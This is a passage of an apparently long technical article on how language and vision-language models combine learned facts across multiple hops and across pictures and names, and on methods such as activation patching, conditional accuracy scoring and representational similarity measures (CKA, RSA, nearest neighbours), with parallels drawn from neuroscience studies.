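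Putting the relevant training document back into the prompt largely solved the problem, both for codebooks and for reversals. Lampinen and colleagues chose that document themselves, so they did not test whether a model could find it. The networks also needed practice at using facts within a single document. Without it, they scored only about 6% on the codebooks and 12% on the reversals. (The group found a smaller benefit for agents looking for new goals in mazes.)

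Models can sometimes draw inferences from facts stored in their weights, without seeing them in the prompt. In both of Lampinen's studies, models got some reversals right this way, as long as the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, a model that knows eagles have wings may connect them with birds without reversing the sentence "birds include eagles". Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine two invented facts after fine-tuning if both had appeared in the same document. In that case, the model might learn to link the first item directly to the last instead of chaining the two facts.

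Having the facts in the prompt is not always enough. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models of up to 8 billion parameters read three people's birth years, then three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. When asked for one of the unstated birth years, no model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing, although all of them could repeat a stated year at least 99% of the time. The largest reached about 50% at best, and most of its advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of background text. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, likewise found that models tend to guess when the prompt contains distracting statements.

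In the railway case, a model with the station walks in its prompt could refer back to them as it answered. If it had only trained on them, it would need to have stored the links in a form it could combine later.

### Larger models and written reasoning

The best models now combine well-known facts much better than these small ones. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) made models immediately answer questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 (2023) got 9.7% of these two-link questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right, and 34% with three links. It did best when a meaningless count from 1 to 300 followed the question; without the count, it got 46% of the two-link questions right. When Greenblatt put tables of the facts in the prompt and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 followed two or three links perfectly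 and four links more than 75% of the time.

Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, reports a further improvement. In one question, the model had to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra was right every time, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. Subramani then made the question longer by replacing "Belgrade" with clues that led to it.

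| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube given as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates from an informal set of 24 questions that Astra can follow at most roughly four or five links, and Sol two or three. Astra runs some of its layers more than once, which may give it several chances to look up a fact. But Zhang and Chen found that repeating layers was not enough in their small networks, which also needed the middle item in the form of an input word.

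A 2025 result from a model with 4 billion parameters is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do. But Greenblatt and Subramani used text questions about facts the models learned in their original training, so their results don't show how well such models would connect a newly taught face with a newly taught number.

Writing out the middle step makes the task much easier. All four models that Balesni and colleagues tested could answer many of the two-link questions about invented people if they reasoned in writing first. Once a model has written that Russ is married to Hay, the name "Hay" is part of its input, just as it was when the model learned where Hay was born. The model can then use the two links one after the other, without needing a stored direct link between Russ and Showing.

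The same should work for Gemma. If it first wrote the name of the person in the photograph, it would only have to answer the kind of question on which it scored 99%. The product would be a realistic forecast. Wen and colleagues asked for the number directly, so their results do not show how close the model would have come to that forecast.

A drawing can serve as the middle step too. Li, Hong and colleagues trained their three models on examples that combined drawing a picture, looking at it and answering a question. For people left out of those examples, the models still got none of the jersey numbers right when they answered directly in text, but they got 4%, 20% and 36% right when they drew the jersey first.

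A tester should therefore test the model both with and without written reasoning. A model that succeeds only with writing has the links but can't combine them silently. If it fails both ways, it may be missing a link, which the direct questions will reveal. The written steps are useful evidence of how the model reached its answer, though Balesni and colleagues caution that they do not always reflect what produced it. Following links in writing also does not show that the model has a map, for the same reason as in the mice.

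Models can also do this reasoning before the test. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave a model its training documents in the prompt, had it write down what followed from them, and added the results to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set greatly improved reversals and other inferences, in many cases beyond what the model achieved with the documents in its prompt. The effect is similar to that of the shortcuts that Shearer and colleagues think people form during rest. But if the generated text includes a withheld pairing, the model has seen it in training and can answer by lookup.

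## When a model recognises the picture but cannot recall the fact

A model that gives a wrong answer about a picture may still have learned the relevant fact. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) describes a LLaVA model that could answer a question about Stonehenge when the question named it, but not when a photograph replaced the name. Gemma had similar trouble with links it had only just learned, whereas LLaVA's facts came from its original training. A test that scores only the final answer would count those facts as missing.

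### The same question, with a name or with a picture

To measure how often this happens, a tester first has to set aside the pictures that the model doesn't recognise. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, did this for 14 models, using a pool of 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia. They asked each model to name the main subject of a picture and dropped the question if the name was wrong. If it was right, they showed the model the picture with a question about the subject, such as who invented it. They put the same question, with the name instead of the picture, to the model's backbone, the text-only language model it was built from. Five of the models learned from pictures and text together from the beginning and have no separate backbone, so for these the same model answered both versions.

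Each model answered 1,000 questions that passed the filter, and 11 of the 14 did worse when shown the picture than when given the name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of them, with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
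| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |

LLaVA-MORE-8B lost 18 points, almost half of what its backbone could answer. Pixtral-Large lost 12 points despite having 124 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which was trained on much more multimodal data than the LLaVA models, did slightly better than its backbone. Four of the 11 declines were only two to four points, and with 1,000 questions, some of that may be chance.

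The comparison is imperfect because training a LLaVA model on pictures also changes the language model inside it, which may have lost some of the facts its backbone knew. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking the same model about each subject by name and by picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B could name 925 of the celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos from their pictures. It correctly answered 45.3% of questions about these when given the name and 27.6% when given the picture. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 47.6% and 43.3%. When asked for the spouse or parent of someone in a picture, the models often gave that person's own name, as if they had stopped after identifying them.

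Ashok and colleagues used a stricter filter, keeping a question only if the model could name the object, could answer when given both the picture and the name, and could not answer from an uninformative picture such as random pixels. They tested seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families. Average accuracy was 84.7% when the models were given the name with an uninformative picture, and 42.1% when they were given the real picture without the name. The gap was widest for the handwritten digits that Stoewer and colleagues also used. On sums such as "the digit in the image + 17", accuracy fell from 98.7% to 31.3%, although the models had already identified each digit and done each sum correctly.

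These models are now old, and the gap has narrowed in stronger ones. *TokenSwap* (2026), which replaces some words in a question with pictures, reports a gap of 47.4% for InternVL2-8B and 4.2% for Gemini-3-Flash. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) found that models still solved maths problems less well from an image of the text than from the text itself. They did well when they transcribed the image first and worked from the transcript, so poor reading was not the main cause.

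### Recognition that comes too late

As with the two-link questions, the order of a model's layers may explain the failure. When a language model processes a name, its early layers retrieve facts about it, and later layers pick out the one that answers the question. A picture enters the model as embeddings that don't resemble any particular word. If the model needs many layers to work out what the picture shows, it identifies the subject only after the layers that would have retrieved the facts.

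To find where the object's identity appears, Venhoff and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell from the internal activity which of 50 kinds of object was in the picture. In three LLaVA models, the classifier did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply from the middle layers on. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy when they answered from pictures, it did well from the start. When recalling facts from pictures, these two models also relied on early layers, as they did for names, but the LLaVA models did not.

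If this explanation is right, writing down the name should help, because the name then passes through every layer as text. Written reasoning raised Pixtral-Large's score from pictures by 15 points and its backbone's score by only four, which almost closed the gap. It closed GPT-4o's gap completely and LLaVA-1.5-13B's by more than half, though LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse. But Gemma-3-27B gained 11 points when it had no gap to close, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 when its gap was two. Written reasoning must also help in other ways, so an improvement is weak evidence that a model had been recognising pictures too late.

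Ashok and colleagues used the model's internal activity to predict failures. In LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, the probability of the eventual answer rose earlier when the model recalled the fact than when it didn't. A linear classifier trained on activity at the 20th layer detected failures to link a picture with a known fact. Its accuracy was 93–99% on four sets of filtered questions, compared with 53–81% for always guessing the more common outcome. On OKVQA, a broader set of questions about pictures, its accuracy was only 64%, compared with 51% for guessing. The classifier seems to detect these linking failures much better than errors in general.

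### Copying activity from one run to another

A classifier can show that a model's internal activity contains some information, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests this. The experimenter saves some of the activity from one run, writes it over the activity in a second run, and lets the second run continue. If the answer changes, the copied activity can affect the answer.

Cohen and colleagues ran LLaVA models on pictures of two different subjects and copied the activity at the picture's positions from one run to the other, one layer at a time. When they copied at or before the middle layer, the model usually named the subject whose activity had been copied in. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the copying abruptly stopped working at layer 20 of 32, apparently because the identity had by then moved to the rest of the input. They concluded that this leaves the model too few layers to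 find the fact. Venhoff and colleagues think the number of remaining layers is only part of the problem, because the layers that retrieve facts come early.

To test this, they gave three LLaVA models the activity that seemed to be missing. For each model, they chose 100 questions that it had answered wrongly from the picture but its backbone had answered correctly from the name. They saved the output of the backbone's early fact-retrieving layers while it read the name, then inserted that output into the LLaVA model while it processed the picture. On average, this corrected 35% of the answers. Inserting the same activity at random positions corrected 16%. A third method, back-patching, corrected 13% by copying the model's own activity at the picture from later layers into earlier ones.

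The result supports the idea that the early layers matter, but 35% is probably a generous estimate. Activity from a name has no obvious position in a picture, so Venhoff and colleagues put it where they estimated it would most favour the backbone's answer. That answer was always correct on these questions, so their method used the right answer to choose the position, while random placement did not. They also reported the result for the best of several ranges of layers.

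If late recognition were the only problem, back-patching should have worked better, because it gives the early layers a picture the model has already partly processed. *Before the Word* (2026) describes a study in which back-patching corrected up to 66% of errors on two-link text questions. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that it closed about a third of the average gap between picture and text versions of five tasks, though with limited benefit for recalling facts. The later activity may be in a form that the early layers can't use. Another possible reason is that Venhoff and colleagues copied layers 6 to 16 in two of the three models, and the identity may not yet have been clear in those layers.

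Patching is in some ways the opposite of silencing hippocampal area CA1, which made mice stop responding correctly to the inferred cue. Silencing tests whether the activity is needed, while patching tests whether supplying it is enough. A behavioural score can't test either, because LLaVA-MORE's 23% would look the same if the facts had been erased. Silencing and patching both need a control for the disturbance they cause, which for patching was placing the patch at random.

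Neither method necessarily reveals where an error began. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) points out that replacing a model's activity at one layer can repair a mistake that arose elsewhere. Copied activity can also fall outside the range the model normally produces, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that it may then activate pathways the model doesn't use for ordinary answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how common such dormant pathways are.

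A patch that has no effect can also mislead. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine vision-language models on pictures that conflicted with associations the models had learned. Replacing activity at the text positions changed 0–2% of answers, while replacing it at all positions changed 60–84%. Testing only the text positions might have suggested that the layer didn't matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining several interventions, such as restoring an answer with one and destroying it with another, and checking that the effects hold on new examples.

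Even a perfect patch would show only that the model had stored the fact. The model could have stored it as a single pairing of a name with an answer, so recovering the fact is no evidence that the model has a map.

### Newer models and unfamiliar objects

Newer models that reason in writing often get questions about pictures wrong because they misidentify the subject. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B on questions about pictures. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from mistaking the subject for something else. When the question named the subject, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

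A model can also fail to recognise something because it does not retrieve what it knows. Min and colleagues chose pictures that a model had identified correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. They then inserted a distinguishing detail into its written reasoning just before it named a wrong candidate. In a painting of Saint Peter, for example, the detail might be the keys that traditionally identify him. This raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1.

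Two studies from October 2026 found large gaps for things that models are less likely to have seen. De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti (2026), in *Tanawpamana*, asked seven models to place each of 499 heritage sites in one of four areas of the Philippines. Gemini-3.5-Flash was right 91.2% of the time from the name and 83.6% from a photograph. GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5 each scored 24 points lower from photographs than from names. De Leon and colleagues found that in most of its errors on photographs, Gemini had mistaken the site for another.

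*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on about 1,000 cultural items, such as regional dishes and musical instruments. GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% on factual questions that named the item and 40.2% on questions that showed a picture of it instead. This gap looks like the failure in the LLaVA models, but Nikandrou and colleagues did not restrict the questions to items that the model recognised. The table compares their results for four models with the rate of recognition multiplied by the rate of recall from the name, the benchmark used earlier for chains of two links.

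| Model | Recognition | Facts from name | Product | Facts from picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.6% | 67.7% | 30.2% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.1% | 52.2% | 22.5% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 36.3% | 47.1% | 17.1% | 28.1% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 25.7% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 20.1% |

All four models did better from pictures than the product predicts. Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that models contain knowledge that they can't retrieve from an image, but recognition failures could account for the whole gap. The models probably exceeded the product because a rough idea of the object is sometimes enough to answer the question. For example, a model that recognises only that an instrument comes from southern India can still correctly answer where people play it.

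Nikandrou and colleagues also edited models to correct their recognition errors. Most methods succeeded almost every time, but the models rarely got better at answering factual questions about the same pictures. In a sample of 435 such answers from Gemma 3 12B, editing corrected 40, made 25 wrong and left 370 unchanged. The model may have lacked some of the facts from the start, but a model can clearly learn to name what a picture shows without being able to use the name for much else.

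### Three scores for every item

To separate these cases, a tester should ask three questions about each item. Does the model recognise the picture? Can it give the fact from the name alone? Can it give the fact from the picture? The tester should report all three scores, and then

conditional accuracy = items right on all three questions / items right on the first two.

The overall scores can't replace this calculation. If we treat GPT-5.2's scores for recognising pictures and for recalling facts from names as shares of the same items, it could have been right on both for anywhere from 12% to 45% of them. Its score of 40.2% for recalling facts from pictures might therefore mean that it recalled nearly every fact it could have been expected to, or that many of its correct answers came from partial recognition.

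In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure on four open models. They first removed questions that any of the models could answer from a blank image. A model counted as recognising a subject if it answered yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. For 13–21% of the questions, depending on the model and the dataset, the model recognised the subject and answered wrongly from the picture, but answered correctly once the question named the subject. For 37–64%, it still answered wrongly when given the name, so it probably didn't know the fact. Vo and colleagues warn that these categories describe how a model did on the checks and may not identify the cause of an error. A model might recognise a moth well enough to accept its name but not well enough to recall where it lives. A model that answered yes or no at random would pass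 the recognition check one time in 16.

Keeping only the facts that the model got right from the name can itself create a gap between the name and picture scores, because the name score is then 100% by construction and some of those answers were lucky. A fair comparison uses a second test from the name, with different wording or a different accompanying picture. In the study by Ashok and colleagues, the models had answered every remaining question correctly with the name and the real picture, but they scored 84.7% with the name and an uninformative picture. The loss from relying on the picture is therefore better measured from 84.7% than from 100%.

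Filtering also leaves each model with a different set of questions. Cohen and colleagues kept 925 subjects for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 3,143 for Qwen2-VL, whose larger set may include more obscure subjects. To compare models, the tester should also score them on the items that passed the filter for every model. Filtering can leave very few items. When Dai and colleagues kept only the puzzles for which a model had read every detail correctly, one model had 389 of 400 left and another had eight. With eight items, a single answer changes the score by 12.5 percentage points.

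A low conditional score can still have more than one cause. Dai and colleagues gave four models cards describing the links in a network and asked for the cheapest route between two points. The models read every link correctly when shown one card at a time, but with 16 links on display they found the route only 13–43% of the time, although it was always three links long. Models can also have trouble matching the two modalities, even when they have nothing to recall. In *Vision-Language Models Struggle to Align Entities across Modalities*, Alonso, Azkune and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture of several objects and a written list of their properties. To name the red object, for example, a model had to see that it was a cylinder and find the cylinder in the list. The best model, Claude 3.5, was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for people.

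The three questions have to change for the railway, because the tester has withheld the word for the clock. To check recognition, the tester can show a new drawing of the clock and ask which of the seven original pictures it matches. To check recall within each modality, the tester can ask which pictures come next to the clock and which words come next to *yorp*. A model that passes these checks but can't give the word for the clock knows the local links between pictures and between words, but has failed either to follow them further or to line up the two maps. If it doesn't know which words are next to *yorp*, the tester can't tell from its wrong answer whether it can get from pictures to words.

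## Comparing the similarity structure of pictures and words

A model may learn which pictures are neighbours on the railway, and which words are, but still fail to match the picture of the clock to its word, possibly because its maps of the pictures and the words have different shapes. Researchers can check this by measuring the similarities among the model's picture embeddings and among its word embeddings, then comparing the two sets of similarities. The two sets of embeddings don't need to share coordinates, so the method also works on a vision model and a language model that were trained separately.

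### Three measures on four stations

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. This example assumes a model uses one number for each picture and each word, and it covers only the junction and the longest branch.

| Station | Picture | Position of picture | Word | Position of word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | kettle | 0 | tovi | 1 |
| C1 | glove | 1 | kifa | 0 |
| C2 | clock | 4 | yorp | 6 |
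| C3 | tree | 6 | wendit | 4 |

The simplest measure, mutual nearest neighbours, ignores distances. The researcher finds the k pictures nearest to each picture and the k words nearest to its word, and counts the stations that appear in both lists:

score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k).

With k = 1, the picture nearest to the kettle is the glove, and the word nearest to *tovi* is *kifa*, the word for the glove. The neighbours match at all four stations, so the score is 1.

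In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher lists the distance between every pair of pictures and the distance between each corresponding pair of words, then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists.

| Pair of stations | Distance between pictures | Distance between words |
|---|---|---|
| kettle and glove | 1 | 1 |
| clock and tree | 2 | 2 |
| glove and clock | 3 | 6 |
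| kettle and clock | 4 | 5 |
| glove and tree | 5 | 4 |
| kettle and tree | 6 | 3 |

Here the correlation is 0.43.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how strongly the two sets of coordinates vary together:

CKA = ‖Cov(X, Y)‖² / (‖Cov(X, X)‖ × ‖Cov(Y, Y)‖),

where Cov(X, Y) is the table of covariances between every picture coordinate and every word coordinate, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. With one coordinate per item, CKA is just the squared correlation between the positions, which is 0.61.

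The same embeddings therefore score 1, 0.43 or 0.61. The stations form the same two close pairs in both modalities, but the positions of the words within each pair are reversed. Swapping *tovi* with *kifa* and *yorp* with *wendit* would make all three scores 1, although every picture would then have the wrong word.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whichever modality they learn from. Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. They measured agreement between models using mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10, and found that stronger language models agreed more closely with vision models.

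Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained only on images, and the language model OpenLLaMA. The score was 0.135, so a picture and its caption shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours on average.

That is low, but well above chance. If two sets of embeddings are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in the other, where n is the number of items. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is 10/1,023, or 0.0098. It is much higher in small tests, such as 1/3 for four stations with k = 1 or seven stations with k = 2.

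### How unrelated embeddings can score well

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA has a chance level that depends on the length of the embeddings, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. In a limited sample, every picture coordinate correlates slightly with every word coordinate by chance. CKA squares these correlations, so positive and negative ones can't cancel out, and longer embeddings have more of them. For n items with unrelated random embeddings of d independent and equally variable coordinates, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for 128 coordinates, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192. Real coordinates overlap in what they encode, which usually makes the effect smaller. But larger models tend to have longer embeddings, so their CKA scores can rise with size even if the picture and word embeddings agree no better.

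Searching for the best layers adds a second bias. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers to compare, so they try every combination and report the highest score. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 give 768 combinations. These comparisons are not independent, because neighbouring layers resemble each other. But if unrelated embeddings pass a threshold 5% of the time, even 20 independent comparisons of them have a 64% chance of producing at least one pass.

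Gröger and colleagues correct both biases with a permutation null, the method that Barron and colleagues used on brain activity:

1. Compute the score for every combination of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle which caption belongs to which picture. Leave the embeddings themselves unchanged, and use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, for example 200 times.
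4. Sort the 201 highest scores, including the real one, from low to high. For a false-positive rate of 5%, take the 191st as the threshold.
5. Calculate the calibrated score, (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), and replace it with 0 if it is negative.

The shuffled embeddings are as long as the real ones and go through the same search, so the threshold includes both biases. The p-value is the number of scores at least as high as the real one, counting the real one, divided by 201.

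The four-station example fails this test. There are only 24 ways to match four words to four pictures, and eight of them give a neighbour score of 1. The same eight give an RSA of at least 0.43, so p = 1/3 on both measures.

The shuffles can also control for how often items appear. If the tester has not equalised this across the railway, the two maps might agree merely because common pictures go with common words. Shuffling words only among stations with the same number of links preserves this frequency match in the null distribution. It leaves 36 possible arrangements of the seven words, so p can't be lower than 1/36, or 0.028.

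### Who is near whom, and how far apart

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and they saw no systematic increase in corrected CKA with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models, but the distances between items did not become systematically more similar. Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

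Koepke and colleagues object that these neighbourhoods are not very local. Ten items out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and two models may share a neighbour only because such a small collection contains nothing closer. When they searched among 15 million items instead, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars in the collection, for example, a vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make. The remaining overlap is still far above chance (less than one in a million), but pairs of models from the same modality kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

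The agreement was stable when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhoods along with the collection, so that they always contained 1% of the items. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. On a standard set of photographs with long captions, their agreement reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. CKA mostly reflects the largest differences between items, whereas RSA depends on the full order of distances, as in the four-station example.

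*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a different objection. Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that use them, so either difference could explain their results. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each modality, the measure finds the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counts the links the two trees share. The four-station trees share two of their three links. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than the permutation null allowed, and the overlap generally increased with model size.

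They then made a shared link count for less if its length differed between the modalities. The score kept 83% of its original value under a tolerant rule that halved the weight of a link twice as long in one modality as in the other. It kept 35% under a stricter rule that reduced a link's weight to 39% for a 10% difference in length, and 5.5% when a difference of just 1% had about the same effect. A stricter rule always lowers the score, but it also flattened the score's increase with model size. The local measure behaved in nearly the same way.

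This is good evidence that models agree more about which items are linked than about how long the links are, but weaker evidence that they agree on the large-scale layout. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so some of the correlation between tree overlap and neighbour overlap (0.968) comes from how the tree is defined.

For a cognitive map, shared neighbourhoods are much less informative than a shared layout. In the four-station example, the nearest neighbours are compatible with eight of the 24 labellings, while the six distances, all different, are compatible with only one. A few taught pairings can make up for this. If the model knows the words for the kettle and the tree, the nearest neighbours alone give the right words for the glove and the clock. A complete set of links would also be enough on the railway, which has no symmetries, but one or two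 shared neighbours out of ten is far from a complete set.

### Noise from single captions

Some of the disagreement comes from the captions. A caption mentions only part of a scene, and two people who describe the same picture will choose different parts. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates this noise from the underlying agreement:

measured CKA = corrected CKA × reliability of the pictures × reliability of the captions.

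The corrected CKA is the value the measurement would approach as the researcher averaged the embeddings of more captions for each scene. Reliability is 1 if a model gives every caption of a scene the same embedding, and lower if the embeddings vary. Kutlu estimated it from 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each, comparing DINOv2 with 16 language models.

With single captions, a text encoder with 22 million parameters beat every language model of about 7 billion parameters by at least 0.097. After the correction, it fell behind one of them, Pythia-6.9B, scoring 0.516 to Pythia's 0.546. The encoder had scored higher with single captions because it treated different captions of the same clip more consistently, with a reliability of 0.577 compared with 0.350 for Pythia. Multiplying each corrected score by its reliability gives 0.30 for the encoder and 0.19 for Pythia, before the reduction for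 the video clips, which is the same for both.

Kutlu tested the method by using two captions per clip to predict the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions. The predictions were off by 0.004 or less on average. A similar test on photographs was too imprecise to pass. Kutlu also tested whether the corrected agreement between vision and language was more than 0.05 below the agreement between vision models. The estimated gap was 0.058, but the margin of error was too wide to tell.

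Poor captions may also explain why Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models with better scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with vision models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on several sets of captions. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and its neighbour overlap with a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. With good captions, the overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. But Herbst and colleagues also used the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so the agreement they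 found may still be coarse.

The invented words on the railway have no captions, but a model's embedding of *yorp* may still vary with the walk the word appears in, so the tester should average the embedding over many walks.

### The same shape without a connection

Even a perfect score would not show that a model can get from a picture to its word. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, models of one type trained separately on two modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation. A rotation changes the coordinates but not the distances, so all three measures would give a score of 1, but neither model would contain the rotation needed to convert one set of coordinates into the other. The researcher supplies the correct picture-word pairings when comparing the distances, whereas the model would have to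 infer them. The comparison does not test whether they can be recovered from the geometry alone.

A high score can also come from memorised pairings. A lookup table that assigns each taught picture and its word the same random list of numbers would score 1 on every measure, because its picture distances and word distances are identical, but it would have learned no relation between items. Contrastive training pushes a model towards giving a picture and its word the same numbers, though not always far. In the comparison by Herbst and colleagues, CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from pairings, had lower neighbour overlap than the best combinations of separately trained models. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model that also learned from pairings, had the highest overlap between pictures and text.

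On the railway, the tester can avoid this problem by measuring similarity before teaching any pairings. It also helps to compare each set of distances with the number of links between stations, as Garvert and colleagues did with brain activity, because the picture and word distances might otherwise match for a reason unrelated to the railway.

None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the shared structure when it answers. To show that, a tester has to change the structure and see whether the answers change with it. Low similarity isn't conclusive either, since Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations did not match.

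### Reading one modality with a decoder trained on the other

Cross-modal decoding is a stricter test than RSA because it requires the two modalities to share a code as well as a similarity structure. The researcher trains a decoder, usually a simple classifier, to predict a property from the activity one modality produces, then applies it unchanged to activity from the other. If the two codes differ by a rotation, the decoder will generally fail even though RSA gives a perfect score.

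*Late Cross-Modal Biases in Neural Spatial Representations Revealed by EEG Decoding* reports that decoders could read the location of a flash from electrical brain activity after 95 milliseconds and the location of a sound after 145. A decoder trained on one sense worked on the other only from about 205 to 690 milliseconds, which suggests that the brain first represents location separately for each sense and then in a common form.

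Use of the same brain region for both senses doesn't show that they share a code. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* compared the voxels (small units of a brain scan) that contributed most to decoding learned rules for sounds with those that contributed most for pictures. The two sets overlapped by 33.4%, more than the 26.9% expected by chance. Yet the evidence was against decoding transferring from one sense to the other, so the region apparently used different codes for the two.

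Barron and colleagues found that hippocampal activity during a sound matched activity during its paired light. This match also requires a shared code, because each voxel or cell has to respond similarly to both. In mice, the match could reflect movement, since hippocampal cells respond to location and the mice took similar paths during a sound and its light (p = 0.014). The researchers therefore analysed the rewarded set alone, where the paths did not match (p = 0.957), and the cell activity still matched (p = 0.002). In people, the similarity remained after the researchers accounted for whether the picture led to money (p = 0.006).

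A decoder may also pick up the response that an animal is preparing. *Subpopulations of neurons in the perirhinal cortex enable both modality-specific and modality-invariant recognition of objects* includes a control for this. A classifier that could distinguish objects across sight and sound did significantly worse on other stimuli that required the same two responses (p = 0.023), so the responses alone could not explain its success.

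A decoder trained on both modalities provides weaker evidence than one trained on one modality and tested on the other. Tyree, Metke and Miller (2023), in *Cross-modal representation of identity in the primate hippocampus*, recorded from the hippocampus of marmosets while the animals saw the faces or heard the voices of others from their colony. The decoder identified the individual with 77.4% accuracy. But Tyree and colleagues do not describe training a decoder on faces and testing it on voices, so theirs might have combined cells that respond to faces with others that respond to voices. Of the 148 cells that preferred one individual, 57 responded to both the face and the voice, 52 only to the face and 39 only to the voice. The marmosets also lived with these individuals, so each pairing of face and voice was already familiar.

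Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, scanned six people as they viewed thousands of pictures and captions. A decoder trained on both did better on captions than one trained on captions alone. They note that decoders in earlier studies always did worse across modalities than within one. They suggest that training a decoder on a single modality does not favour the features that both modalities share.

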